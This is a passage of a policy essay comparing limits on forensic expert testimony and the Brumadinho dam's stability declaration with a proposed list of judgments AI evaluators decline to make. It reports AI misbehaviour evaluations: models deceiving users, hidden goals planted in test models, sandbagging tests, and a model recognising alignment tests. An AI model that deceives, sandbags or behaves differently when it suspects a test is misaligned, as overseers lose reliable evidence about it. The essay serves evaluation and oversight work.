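Fingerprint and firearms examiners may go further. The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020) allows an examiner to conclude that two prints came from the same source. The department's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Firearms/Toolmarks Discipline* (2023) allows the same conclusion about the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases.

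| Subject | What the examiner may say | What the examiner may not say |
|---|---|---|
| Source of a hair | This person is a possible source, and so are others | The hair came from this person "to the exclusion of all other sources" |
| Source of a fingerprint or toolmark | Both marks came from the same source, and the chance that they did not is "so small that it is negligible" | The same, with "absolute or 100% certainty" or "to the exclusion of all other sources" |
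| Reliability of the method | A statistic based on "relevant and appropriate data" | The method is "infallible" or has a "zero error rate" |
| The examiner's experience | The number of past examinations, as a qualification | The number of past examinations, as a measure of accuracy |

The Department also bars "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" and similar phrases. One of the psychiatrists at Thomas Barefoot's trial used a version, "within reasonable psychiatric certainty", which sounds precise but has no agreed meaning. Examiners may still use such phrases if a judge or the law requires them to. A list of judgments that experts decline to make is supposed to apply no matter who asks, but this exception lets a judge, who has the most power to insist, override it.

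The rule on statistics has become less strict. An earlier Department of Justice proposal would have barred hair examiners from giving any probability. Now they may give one if they have the data.

The documents apply only to the Department's own examiners, and a defendant cannot enforce them in court. The Department states that nobody should infer from the new wording that earlier testimony was wrong, although the FBI had already found errors in 257 transcripts.

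### Whether "source identification" still overstates

Critics argue that the approved conclusion for fingerprints and guns is itself an overstatement. Forensic Resources' *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reporting for Fingerprints* quotes comments on the draft from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association objected that nobody knows how rare particular fingerprint patterns are, so an examiner who does not expect to see a pattern on another finger is speculating and should not use the word "identification". Cole (2018), in *Forensics, Justice, and the Case for Science-Based Decision Making*, accused the Department of ignoring best scientific practice when it released eight of the documents that July.

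Daniel Capra, a law professor, has been the reporter, or chief drafter, for the committee on the federal evidence rules since 1996. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), he recalls hearing the difference between a "source identification" and a "match" explained at four meetings without ever understanding it, and he doubts that a juror could do better.

Capra is right that the distinction is very hard to maintain. If a print came from Smith's left thumb, it did not come from anyone else's, so an examiner who states the first and disclaims the second has not weakened the claim. The Department's definition does present the conclusion as an examiner's opinion, with no statistical basis, but examiners don't have to recite the definition to the jury. The hair rules are better in this respect because they require the examiner to give the warning along with the conclusion.

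An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by refusing to call a model safe and then calling its chance of deceiving users "negligible". If the evaluator has no figure for that chance, calling it negligible is no better supported than calling the model safe.

### Rule 702 and the judge's part

The Department's documents also helped defeat a stricter version of Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which sets the conditions for expert testimony in federal courts. Capra's committee spent six years revising the rule. Capra drafted a clause requiring that an expert "does not overstate the conclusions that reasonably may be drawn" from the method, and supported it with a digest of cases suggesting that forensic experts overstated their conclusions in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases.

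The Department asked the committee to wait until it could see how the Department's own documents worked. Capra objected that these would not bind the state examiners who often testify about guns in federal cases, and that a later administration could withdraw them. Some members thought the existing rule already covered overstatement. Others worried that lawyers would argue over every adverb, for example over whether a crash expert could say a driver had "definitely" caused an accident.

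The committee settled on a smaller change, which took effect on 1 December 2023. The side that offers an expert must now show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's opinion "reflects a reliable application" of the method to the facts. In the official note to the rule, the committee tells forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty, or of reasonable scientific certainty, if their method is subjective. It also tells judges to ask for an error rate where possible. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, says that under the amendment they should make sure experts do not overstate their conclusions. The Department reviewed the amendment and decided its documents needed no changes.

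The committee's worry about adverbs is a reason for AI evaluators to list the specific statements they will not make. It is easier to check a report against "we will not state that a model never deceives" than against "we will not overstate our findings", which people could argue about for every report. The list would also have to cover equivalent wordings, as the accountants' ban does.

Judges and written rules have to counteract a market that rewards experts for sounding certain. Capra cites a survey in which 84 percent of lawyers considered adamancy important when choosing an expert, and 64 percent of experts believed that willingness to draw firm conclusions mattered for getting hired. One author also warned that examiners who accept a judge's limits on their wording risk losing credibility in future cases. The Texas Forensic Science Commission replied that it knew of no evidence for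 this and that limits on testimony are common.

Under English law, the Criminal Procedure Rules require experts to give the court objective and unbiased opinions, and this duty overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. When testifying, they must also tell the court if a question falls outside their expertise. This requirement applies even to questions that nobody thought to put on a list. But it would do little about an expert who sincerely believes that a weak method is strong, as may well have been true of many FBI hair examiners.

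### What jurors hear

Changing an expert's wording helps only if listeners notice the difference. For *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) gave 1,420 people a summary of a criminal case that included a firearms examiner's conclusion in one of seven wordings, then asked whether they would convict. A "match" tripled the rate of guilty verdicts compared with an inconclusive result. Softer versions, including a match to a "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty", had the same effect. Only the most cautious wording, that the defendant's gun "cannot be excluded" as the source, had a smaller effect, and it still doubled the rate.

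This was a problem for judges who had tried to compensate for weak evidence by restricting how examiners described it. Some had let examiners testify to a match as long as they called it reasonably certain. Judge Todd Edelman of Washington, D.C., had chosen the only wording that worked when he limited an examiner to "cannot be excluded". *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) treats his ruling as part of a wider change in how judges review such evidence.

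"Consistent with", the phrase from Kirk Odom's trial, is another popular compromise. Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025), in *Ineffectiveness of the “Consistent with” Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*, tested it on people who read a case file about a shooting in a public place. Stetson University's *Words Count* (2025) gives the results from an Illinois ruling that relied on the research:

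| Examiner's conclusion | Guilty votes |
|---|---|
| The gun was "identified" as the source | 47.3% |
| The marks were "consistent with" the gun | 47.6% |
| The gun "could not be excluded" | 32.7% |

The participants treated "consistent with" and "identified" as the same, although "consistent with" is logically far weaker, since marks can be consistent with many guns. In *State v. Kimberley*, the Illinois judge barred the examiner's identification altogether, partly because the method was subjective and had no settled error rate. The prosecutors could still show that the cartridge cases were all .40 calibre. This is a good substitute because an examiner can measure calibre and a juror is unlikely to mistake a shared calibre for a match.

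In a second experiment with 1,260 people, Garrett and colleagues found that cross-examination did not affect verdicts. *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence* (Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper, 2025) found that experts who conveyed high certainty made jurors more certain, and that cross-examination reduced this certainty. The results may be compatible, because a juror can become less certain and still vote to convict.

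Other information seems to affect verdicts more. In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony* (Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich), guilty verdicts fell significantly when the defence called its own expert. In another, reported in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (Garrett, Crozier and Grady, 2020), 897 people read testimony about either fingerprints or a new method of comparing voices. Those who were told the error rate voted guilty less often in the fingerprint cases but not in the voice cases, where people were already more sceptical.

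Participants in the 2020 firearms experiments read a summary instead of watching a trial, and did not deliberate with other jurors. The experiments also measured whether verdicts changed, not whether they became more accurate. Wording can be too weak as well as too strong. If examiners wrongly linked two different guns only once in 1,000 comparisons, "cannot be excluded" would greatly understate the strength of their evidence, and some guilty people would go free.

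Officials who read AI evaluations know more about the subject than these participants did, but they could easily make a similar mistake, such as taking "we found no deception in 10,000 conversations" to mean that the model is honest. The firearms results suggest that it might help to state what remains possible, for example "we cannot exclude that the model deceives users in up to 0.03 percent of conversations".

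### Questions reserved for the jury

The rules so far stop experts from claiming more than their evidence supports, so better evidence could justify lifting them. Federal Rule of Evidence 704(b) bars experts in criminal cases from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime or a defence requires. This ban would apply however strong the expert's evidence was, because such matters are "for the trier of fact alone", usually the jury.

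Many American courts once stopped witnesses from answering any question that the jury had to decide. The federal rules abandoned that approach in 1975. In 1981, John Hinckley shot President Ronald Reagan, and experts for each side disagreed at his trial about whether he was insane. The jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity. Congress responded by restoring the ban, but only for questions about mental states.

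The US Supreme Court's *Diaz v. United States* (2024) shows how close an expert can come to making the barred statement. In August 2020, border officers found 54 pounds of methamphetamine hidden in a car that Delilah Diaz was driving from Mexico. To convict her, prosecutors had to prove that she knew the drugs were there. She said that she didn't, and that the car belonged to a boyfriend.

The prosecutors called Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent, as an expert on drug trafficking. The trial judge would not let Flood testify that all couriers know what they are carrying, but let him say that most do. He told the jury that "in most circumstances, the driver knows", because traffickers rarely trust such valuable cargo to someone who might drive it to the wrong place. He had not worked on Diaz's case and admitted that some couriers do not know. The jury convicted Diaz.

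The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that an expert who says all couriers know they are carrying drugs has also said that Diaz knew, while one who says most of them know leaves the jury to decide whether she was like most couriers. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented. He wrote that an expert plainly could not testify that Diaz "most likely knew", and he saw no real difference between that and testimony about most people like her. He asked what the court would do if an expert said that 99 percent of couriers know.

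Thomas's distinction is sound for a bare majority, since "most" leaves the jury a great deal to decide, but it weakens as the percentage rises. A juror who heard "99 percent" and knew nothing else about Diaz would conclude that she almost certainly knew, which is the opinion the rule forbids. The Court did not set an upper limit. In this case the jury had plenty of other evidence, including the fact that Diaz did not know her supposed boyfriend's phone number or where he lived. She later confessed that she had invented the story about him.

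Gorsuch noted that government agents used to testify, often successfully, that all couriers know they are carrying drugs. They stopped after prosecutors encountered too much evidence of couriers who did not know. Nobody knows how many people are in prison because of that testimony. Gorsuch also suspected that the newer claim, that most couriers know, was circular, because each conviction it helps to win becomes another example of a courier who knew.

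An AI evaluator that leaves the acceptability decision to a regulator could come just as close to making it, for instance by reporting that most models with similar results have gone on sale. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who agreed with Thomas, pointed to protections in court. The defence can use the same kind of evidence, as Diaz did when she called a car specialist to testify that a driver could not have known about the drugs, and the judge can remind jurors that the decision is theirs. A regulator reading an evaluator's report has no judge to give that reminder.

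## The stability declaration for the Brumadinho dam

Brazil's mining regulator required an engineer to state whether each mining dam was stable, whereas American evidence rules bar experts from answering some questions. In 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, declared that the mining company Vale's dam at the Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine, near the town of Brumadinho, was stable. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people. Relatives usually count 272 because they include the unborn children of two pregnant victims.

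The dam held back tailings, the wet waste left after a mine processes its ore. Its owners had raised it in stages to 86 metres, building new stages partly on top of the waste. Vale had stopped adding waste in 2016, but its offices and canteen were still just below the dam, and many of the dead were working or eating there.

### What the rules asked for

Under rules Brazil adopted in 2017, a mining company had to send the regulator a stability declaration, signed by an engineer, twice a year for each of its larger dams. If the company sent nothing, or the engineer would not attest that the dam was stable, the regulator had to close the dam.

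The client therefore had a strong reason to keep the engineer from refusing, as clients do under the SEC's rule on audit opinions. The engineer could not use the form to say that the dam would probably hold unless something disturbed it.

### The factor of safety

Engineers summarise a dam's stability as a factor of safety, which is the strength resisting collapse divided by the load pushing the dam towards it. At 1.0 the two are equal and the dam is about to fail, while at 1.5 the dam is 50% stronger than it needs to be.

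One dam can have several factors of safety, because wet tailings do not have one fixed strength. The "drained" factor applies when the load changes slowly enough for water to drain out, which lets the grains grip each other. The "undrained" factor applies when something disturbs the tailings too quickly for the water to escape. The water then takes up the pressure, the grains lose their grip, and loose tailings can suddenly flow like a liquid (liquefaction).

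Brazil's technical standard set a minimum of 1.5 for the drained factor, and the dam met it. The standard left the minimum for the undrained factor to the engineer's judgment. Experts whom Vale consulted in 2017 recommended at least 1.3. TÜV SÜD calculated 1.09, and another consultant, Potamos, had earlier calculated 1.06.

Engineers want a margin because they estimate the strength of a whole dam from a limited number of samples and probes. Suppose their estimates are typically off by 10 percent in either direction (a standard deviation of 10 percent, with errors following a bell curve). The margins then compare as follows:

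| Calculated factor | Overestimate of strength that would use up the margin | Chance that the true factor is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.06 (Potamos) | 6% | 29% |
| 1.09 (TÜV SÜD) | 9% | 20% |
| 1.3 (recommended minimum) | 30% | 1% |

The 10 percent is an assumption. The undrained factor matters only if something disturbs the tailings, so the last column is not the chance of a collapse. But the column shows why the difference between 1.09 and 1.3 is much larger than it looks.

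### How 1.09 became a yes

According to Brazilian prosecutors, Potamos would not certify the dam with a safety factor so far below 1.3, and Vale gave the work to TÜV SÜD. The SEC (2022), which sued Vale for misleading investors, similarly alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates from 2016, and had removed auditors who threatened its ability to get them. If that is right, Vale shopped for an auditor who would sign the declaration the regulator required. No court has yet ruled on the allegation after a full trial.

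TÜV SÜD's engineers at first reached the same view as Potamos. In May 2018 one of them wrote to colleagues that the dam would fall short of 1.3. He wrote that, strictly speaking, they could not sign the declaration, so the whole mine would have to stop work. The engineers then accepted a lower minimum, which the standard allowed them to choose, and the dam passed. TÜV SÜD signed declarations in June and September 2018.

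After the collapse, one of the engineers who certified the dam told police that a Vale manager had asked him in a meeting whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign the declaration. He said he replied that it would if Vale carried out the recommendations in TÜV SÜD's report. He took the question as a threat that the firm could lose its contract. The engineer had a criminal case to worry about, so he had a reason to emphasise the pressure, but the emails from May 2018 also show engineers expecting Vale to push them.

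TÜV SÜD's technical report warned that a high water level or vibrations, for instance from blasting or heavy vehicles, could set off liquefaction, and it recommended preventing both. An engineer who read the whole report would have understood that the dam was stable only if nothing disturbed it, but the declaration called the dam stable without stating any conditions.

The regulator knew even less than TÜV SÜD. In November 2019 it concluded that Vale had failed to report problems at the dam, including one during the installation of drains in June 2018, and that the regulator could have taken precautions if it had known. Vale's own internal report of October 2018 put the chance of a collapse at about one in 5,000 a year, twice the maximum that company policy allowed. Vale had therefore decided in advance how much risk was acceptable, but did not act when the dam exceeded that limit.

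### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

Vale has maintained that specialists had certified the dam and that nothing indicated an imminent collapse. A panel of four experts hired by Vale's lawyers supported the second claim in December 2019. The dam's instruments had shown no significant movement before the collapse, and drone footage from a week earlier showed no sign of distress.

The panel attributed the collapse to liquefaction. It thought the tailings had been slowly deforming under a constant load and that heavy rain had weakened them further. In 2021 a Spanish research centre working for Brazilian prosecutors agreed that the tailings had liquefied but thought a contractor drilling a borehole in the dam could have triggered it.

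The lack of warning signs is a weak defence of the declaration, because liquefaction happens suddenly and engineers use the undrained factor because they may not get a warning. The calculation covered the right danger and showed that the margin was thin. But a low factor did not mean the dam was about to fall. It had stood for more than two years after Vale stopped adding waste, and an engineer who refused to sign could easily have looked overcautious.

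### The certifier's defence in Munich

About 1,500 relatives, survivors and affected municipalities are suing TÜV SÜD's parent company in Munich for more than €600 million. They argue that if the subsidiary had refused to issue the declaration, the authorities would have evacuated communities and people would not have gone into the mine (Schebitz, *Dammbruch Brumadinho*, 2026). TÜV SÜD denies liability and says that the declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time.

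That defence is stronger than it sounds, because the standard left the undrained minimum to the engineer. But the purpose of that discretion is to let engineers choose a minimum on engineering grounds. If they chose it because the dam could not meet the usual one, they followed the standard's wording but defeated its purpose.

The court is now trying to establish whether the German parent company shares responsibility for the dam's collapse. ANTENNE BAYERN's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter* reports that the judges mainly want to know what data a German engineer had and whether he could tell from them if the dam was stable. The first witness, one of two Brazilian engineers due to testify, said on 2 December 2026 that colleagues had seen the German engineer as a kind of superior. Knauth (2026), in *Unfall*, also quotes the claimants' lawyer, Jan Erik Spangenberg, as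 saying that Brazilian staff presented their doubts to the German engineer and that the decision to certify came immediately afterwards.

The last of three hearings is due on 10 December. The parties tried and failed to settle in 2021, and the technical reports the court ordered had still not arrived in late November (KNA, 2026, *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter*).

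### Prosecutions and fines

In January 2020 Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, with intentional homicide. Under Brazilian law, intent can include knowingly accepting the risk that someone will die. Prosecutors also charged both companies with environmental crimes. A long dispute followed over whether a state or a federal court should hear the case, and the trial began only in February 2026.

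Three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale then asked Brazil's Superior Court of Justice to throw out the proceedings (Costa, 2026, *Brumadinho*). The court refused in June (Carneiro, 2026, *Tragédia de Brumadinho*). Earlier that month it had reopened the case against Fábio Schvartsman, who was Vale's president when the dam collapsed.

Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager for negligent homicide since 2019 but have not charged him. ECCHR, a human rights group that supported the criminal complaint, warns in its press release *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* that the time limit expires in January 2029.

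Vale has paid far more than its certifier so far. In 2021 it reached a settlement worth 37.7 billion reais, then about $7 billion, with the state of Minas Gerais and other public authorities. In 2022 Brazil's federal comptroller fined it 86 million reais for obstructing the regulator's supervision, partly by submitting a positive declaration that should have been negative. Vale disputed the decision. Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022) reports that Vale also denied the SEC's allegations. Vale settled with the SEC in 2023 for $55.9 million.

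Aid for people affected by the collapse is still in dispute in the courts. Teixeira reported on 10 November 2026 that judges had upheld a freeze on money Vale had deposited for this aid (*STJ mantém suspensão de saques de novo auxílio a vítimas de Brumadinho*). Edson Fachin, a Supreme Court justice, later released the money at the municipality's request (Correio do Povo, *Fachin derruba decisão do STJ e libera novo auxílio a atingidos*).

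### What Brazil changed

Brazil kept the declaration but gave engineers much less discretion in making it. The old form lacked suitable criteria, and the regulator in effect supplied them in August 2019 by setting a minimum undrained factor of safety of 1.3. An engineer who calculates 1.09 can no longer choose a lower minimum that the dam will meet.

The government also reduced its reliance on the engineer's answer. It banned dams built on top of their own tailings, and a 2020 law required companies to dismantle the existing ones. Companies missed the original deadline of February 2022 for many of these dams. The government also restricted new buildings and workplaces in areas that a collapse would reach before rescuers could. Keeping a workplace such as a canteen out of these areas protects the people in it even if the engineer is wrong about the dam.

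### What a refusal could have done

Two weeks after the collapse, the consultancy Walm refused to declare another Vale dam stable, at the Gongo Soco mine. The regulator ordered an evacuation, and about 500 people left their homes. In April 2019 the regulator closed 56 dams that lacked a positive declaration. These cases support the claimants' argument in Munich that a refusal would have led to action. The evidence is imperfect because officials were far more alert in early 2019 than they had been in September 2018. Refusing to sign can also do a lot of harm. The Gongo Soco dam did not collapse, and many residents could not return for years.

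If TÜV SÜD had published a rule in 2017 never to declare a dam stable when its undrained factor was below 1.3, the answer to the Vale manager's question would already have been no. Its engineers thought in May 2018 that they should not sign below that figure, but they could drop this view privately. With a published rule, signing would have meant breaking a public commitment, and prosecutors or a rival could have cited the breach later.

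Unless every firm had followed the same rule, Vale could still have looked for a third one, and TÜV SÜD might have lost the contract, as Potamos seems to have done. If Potamos had also been required to tell the regulator that Vale had replaced it, the regulator would have learned in late 2017 or early 2018 that one consultant had found a safety factor of 1.06 and would not sign.

A published rule also would not have given TÜV SÜD better samples or made Vale report the problem with the drains. Engineers under enough pressure might have adjusted their assumptions about the strength of the tailings until the result reached 1.3. The regulator could have detected this only by looking at the calculation.

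A broader rule against calling any dam stable would have been worse. Every mine with a dam would have had to close or find a less scrupulous engineer, even though many dams had comfortable margins that an engineer could properly confirm. AI evaluators can more easily justify a general refusal because they have no agreed minimum to check a model against. They would still need to give the regulator the equivalent of this statement, which the Brazilian form had no room for: "The undrained factor is 1.09, experts recommend at least 1.3, and vibration or rising water could cause a sudden collapse."

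## A draft list of judgments for AI evaluators to decline

The UK government has said its own evaluators will not call an AI model safe, and METR has asked people not to describe its early work as auditing. But no evaluator or network of evaluators appears to have published a full list of judgments it declines to give. Existing guidance mostly covers how to run and report tests, though parts of it would fit well in such a list.

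### What evaluators have already ruled out

Since its founding, the UK's AISI has declined to declare AI systems safe. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the goal of AISI's tests was not to "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'", and that AISI would not be responsible for decisions to release models. Three months later the AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, repeated this and gave its reasons: the science was young, it had "virtually no established standards of best practice", and AISI's tests were not a comprehensive assessment of a model's safety.

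AISI now coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. In July, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance tells evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring before they start, because the definition "bounds the scope of the claims" they can make afterwards. It does not cover how to interpret results, tests of AI agents, or tests of how a model tends to behave, which include most tests for deception. The network plans further guidance, especially on agents.

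The network builds on a draft from the US standards agency, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which acknowledges that automated tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Members of the network have agreed that evaluators should state their uncertainties when they use results to support claims about the real world. However, they could not agree on how flexible a template for reports should be, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They would probably find it even harder to agree on a list of judgments to decline.

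The most useful rule for the list comes from a developer, in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). If a model's score is still rising as testers use more computing power, OpenAI wants them to report the score for that budget and not call it a ceiling. In effect, they decline to judge the most the model can do and report what they measured instead. In one of AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at 100 million. The playbook covers claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold and how it compares with other models. It leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment, which evaluators find hardest to support.

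### Three grounds for declining

An evaluator has good grounds to put a judgment on its list in three situations:

- **No suitable criteria exist.** Two competent evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about the judgment, as accountants could about solvency.
- **No feasible evidence could support it.** The meaning is clear enough, but nobody could run enough tests to justify the claim.
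- **The decision belongs to someone else.** Even an evaluator who knew the exact risk would have no authority to accept it on the public's behalf.

AISI's early statements contain a version of all three reasons. AISI had no standards to apply, its tests might not reveal the limits of what a model could do, and other people decided whether to release the model. AISI did not say which reason would have been enough by itself. Good standards would give AISI criteria for "safe" but no authority over releases.

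The reason for declining a judgment also determines whether an evaluator should decline the opposite judgment. One clear case of deception disproves "this model never deceives", so an evaluator that lacks evidence for the claim can still find evidence against it. An evaluator with no authority to call a risk acceptable can't call it unacceptable either, though it can report that the risk exceeds a regulator's limit. If there are no criteria for "safe", then "unsafe" is just as vague, so the evaluator should name the danger it found instead.

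A judgment does not belong on the list if the evaluator is only temporarily unable to make it. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested early versions of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement that ARC would need to test the final version and further train the model itself before it could make "a reliable judgment" of the model's risky abilities. OpenAI could have removed both obstacles. If ARC had instead announced that it never judged such abilities, nobody would have had a reason to ask OpenAI for better access. An evaluator that lacks time or the right model version should therefore say so in the individual report, along with what it would need to finish the job.

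### The list

The list could open with: "We will not state any of the following, in these or equivalent words, whoever asks. We will always report a danger that we find." Six entries would cover most of what regulators are likely to ask. The substitute statements use invented figures.

| Declined judgment | Ground | Substitute statement |
|---|---|---|
| "The model is safe" | No suitable criteria | "With its public safeguards on, version 3.2 gave usable help with 4 of our 500 requests about biological weapons." |
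| "It will never deceive" | No feasible evidence | "We found no deception in 3,000 tasks, but the model could still deceive users in up to 0.16 percent of similar tasks." |
| "It has no hidden goals" | No feasible evidence | "Our methods exposed 14 of 20 hidden goals that another team had trained into test models. They exposed none in this one." |
| "The risk is acceptable" | The decision belongs to a regulator, lawmakers or, for now, the developer | "We put the chance that this model contributes to 50 or more deaths next year at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000." |
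| "It complies with the law" | The decision belongs to a regulator or court | "The developer's framework requires 12 tests before release. We found records of 11." |
| "It will remain safe after modification" | No feasible evidence | "These results apply only to version 3.2. When we retrained it on 200 harmful examples, it stopped refusing in three of five attempts." |

Evaluators could also decline to judge whether a model has hidden goals for lack of criteria, since researchers do not agree on what counts as a goal inside a model. The substitute avoids this problem by counting goals that someone deliberately put there. Methods that expose 14 of 20 planted goals would miss about three in ten similar goals, and perhaps a larger share of those that arise by accident.

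The entry on legal compliance applies only when the answer depends on what a legal term such as "adequate" or "reasonable" means. An auditor can still say whether a developer followed its own protocols, as California will require. The last entry matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain, because an evaluator can test a few likely modifications but not every one users will think of.

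Regulators will also ask whether a new model is safer than the old one. An evaluator can answer this for a particular danger if it gives both models the same tasks, scoring and budget, and the difference in their results is larger than chance would produce. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 89 percent, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. If these scores counted refusals of dangerous requests, the evaluator should say it cannot tell which model refuses more reliably.

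### A substitute statement in full

The short versions in the table leave out most of what a regulator needs. If a regulator asked whether Model A, an office assistant made by a fictional company called Northfield, would ever deceive its users, a full reply might read:

> We cannot say that Model A will never deceive its users. We found no deception in 3,000 office tasks, but the model could still deceive users in up to 0.16 percent of similar tasks, or 1,600 in every million. We count it as deception when the model tells a user something that its own reasoning or record of actions shows to be false. We tested version 3.2 with the instructions, tools and safeguards that Northfield's customers had on 11 January 2027. We adapted each task from a different real request and ran it once, with a budget of 2 million tokens. A second AI model checked every transcript and flagged nine, which our staff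 judged to be false alarms. This checker had caught 180 of 200 deceptions that we planted in other transcripts. When we asked Model A which tasks were tests, it picked out 30 percent of them. Our limit of 0.16 percent has 95 percent confidence and assumes that the checker misses one deception in ten and that Model A was always honest in the tasks it recognised. We worked from 11 to 29 January and could read the model's reasoning, but Northfield refused to let us test the version that its own staff use. Northfield paid for the computing but not for our time. It could correct factual errors in this statement but could not change our conclusions. This statement expires on 30 April 2027, or earlier if Northfield changes the model, its instructions, its tools or its safeguards.

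The limit comes from the rule of three. If the 30 percent of tasks that the model recognised provide no evidence, 2,100 are left. A checker that catches 90 percent of deceptions makes those equivalent to about 1,890 perfectly checked tasks, so the limit is 3 divided by 1,890, or 0.16 percent. Without the two corrections, the evaluator would have reported 0.1 percent. Planted deceptions may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the true limit is higher.

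The first paragraph gives the result and its limit together because many officials will quote only that paragraph. OpenAI asks for the tested set-up, the budget and the checks on validity, and ISED asks for the evaluator's ties to the developer. The evaluator should not publish the tasks, because Northfield could train its next model on them. It could show them to the regulator in confidence.

The expiry date is the least scientific part of the statement. Brundage and colleagues suggest either a fixed period or a "live" certificate that lapses after a material change, but they admit that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count. If Northfield updates Model A every week, the statement will last a week, and the evaluator would do better to automate the tests and rerun them after each update.

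A statement can also look careful when the work behind it is poor. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a method for restricting the safety claims that people draw from tests, and warns that someone could borrow its vocabulary without doing the tests. A regulator should therefore occasionally ask a second evaluator to repeat the work behind a substitute statement.

### Questions that evaluators must answer

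A list of questions that evaluators decline should come with a list of questions they promise to answer. Otherwise, evaluators could use the first list to avoid awkward subjects. A regulator should always be able to ask what worried the evaluator, what access the developer refused, how likely serious harm is, and what would change the evaluator's mind.

An evaluator's worries can matter more than its scores. A regulator who saw only Apollo's scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, would have been too confident. Apollo tested whether the model would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly, which was reassuring. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found clear signs in 52 percent of these samples that it suspected a test of its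 alignment. Apollo found no such signs in comparison samples where the model had no incentive to do badly.

Evaluators may hesitate to publish a worry they cannot prove. METR has said it set a relatively high bar for contesting the redactions companies requested in its *Frontier Risk Report*, partly to keep good relations with them. Evaluators could share such worries more easily if they made a standing promise to report them to regulators, in confidence where necessary, because a company could not then treat the disclosure as a hostile act.

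Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without a good reason, and they cite financial audit standards as precedent. Under those standards, however, missing evidence alone never leads to an adverse opinion. AI evaluators should follow financial auditors and report exactly what access the developer refused and which conclusions they could not reach as a result. The regulator can then decide whether the refusal looks suspicious.

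It is best to ask before testing what would change an evaluator's mind. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and standards for success in advance, so that they cannot adjust these to fit the results. France's evaluation institute similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first which results would change the next step. A test is not worth running if no result would change the evaluator's conclusion or the regulator's decision.

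### Whether to ban the subject or the wording

The likelihood of serious harm is the hardest of these questions to let evaluators answer, because "very low" can sound much like "safe". An evaluator could avoid this problem by refusing to discuss catastrophic risk at all, as accountants refuse to give any assurance about solvency.

In its reviews of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. If METR had been barred from judging that risk, it could still have published its criticisms of Anthropic's staff survey, but regulators and other readers would not have learned that it shared Anthropic's conclusion. Many would have thought the model more dangerous than METR did.

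The case for banning estimates of catastrophic risk is that readers ignore qualifications. Jurors treated "consistent with" as an identification, and officials may treat "very low" as permission. But accountants banned judgments about solvency because they had no agreed definition of it, whereas lawmakers have already defined catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and damage. Evaluators have weak evidence about how likely such a catastrophe is, but they can express that uncertainty by giving a wide range.

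The list should therefore ban only the unqualified wording. An evaluator could give an opinion on catastrophic risk if it named the harm, the period, a numerical range and the main evidence. METR's "very low" would not pass, because it came without a figure. Neither would Brundage and colleagues' example of a clear conclusion, in which the auditor simply agrees with the company that its models currently pose a low risk.

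"Very low" is a guess that hides how rough it is. Some evaluators will object that any figure would also be a guess, and often it would be, but a range such as "between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000" shows the regulator how little the evaluator knows and lets the regulator plan for the worse end.

An evaluator who can put a number on a risk still lacks the authority to decide whether it is acceptable. The list should ban that judgment in any wording, including "low enough to release".

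### Grading conclusions by strength

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors grade their conclusions instead of declining to give some of them. Each of their four AI Assurance Levels supports a different kind of conclusion:

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks with one system, including several versions of the model and some internal information | In three weeks, the auditor found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
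| 2 (moderate) | Months, with internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
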